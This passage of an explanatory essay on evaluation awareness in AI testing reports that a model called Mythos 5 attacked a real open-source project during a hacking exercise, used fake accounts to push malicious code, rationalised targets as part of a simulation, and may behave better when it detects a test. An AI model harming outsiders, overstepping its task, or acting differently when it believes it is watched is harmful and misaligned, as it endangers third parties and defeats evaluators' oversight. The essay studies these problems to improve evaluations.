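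In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

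Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in these scenarios, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test. Evaluators could investigate this by applying the definition of clean software. Suppose a model attacks in 2 of 100 runs when the task contains obvious signs of a test, and in 20 of 100 after evaluators remove them. If they allow a difference of at most five percentage points, the model fails. Evaluators still have to choose that threshold, and the model may notice signs of a test that they overlooked.

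A more realistic test leaves fewer signs that it is a test, and *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists making tests resemble real use as a possible remedy. Regulators made diesel tests more realistic by moving them to the road. Realistic tests of AI agents can be dangerous, however. AISI's exercise gave the model access to the real internet, and the model attacked a real project. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests, which protects outsiders but may make the tests easier to recognize.
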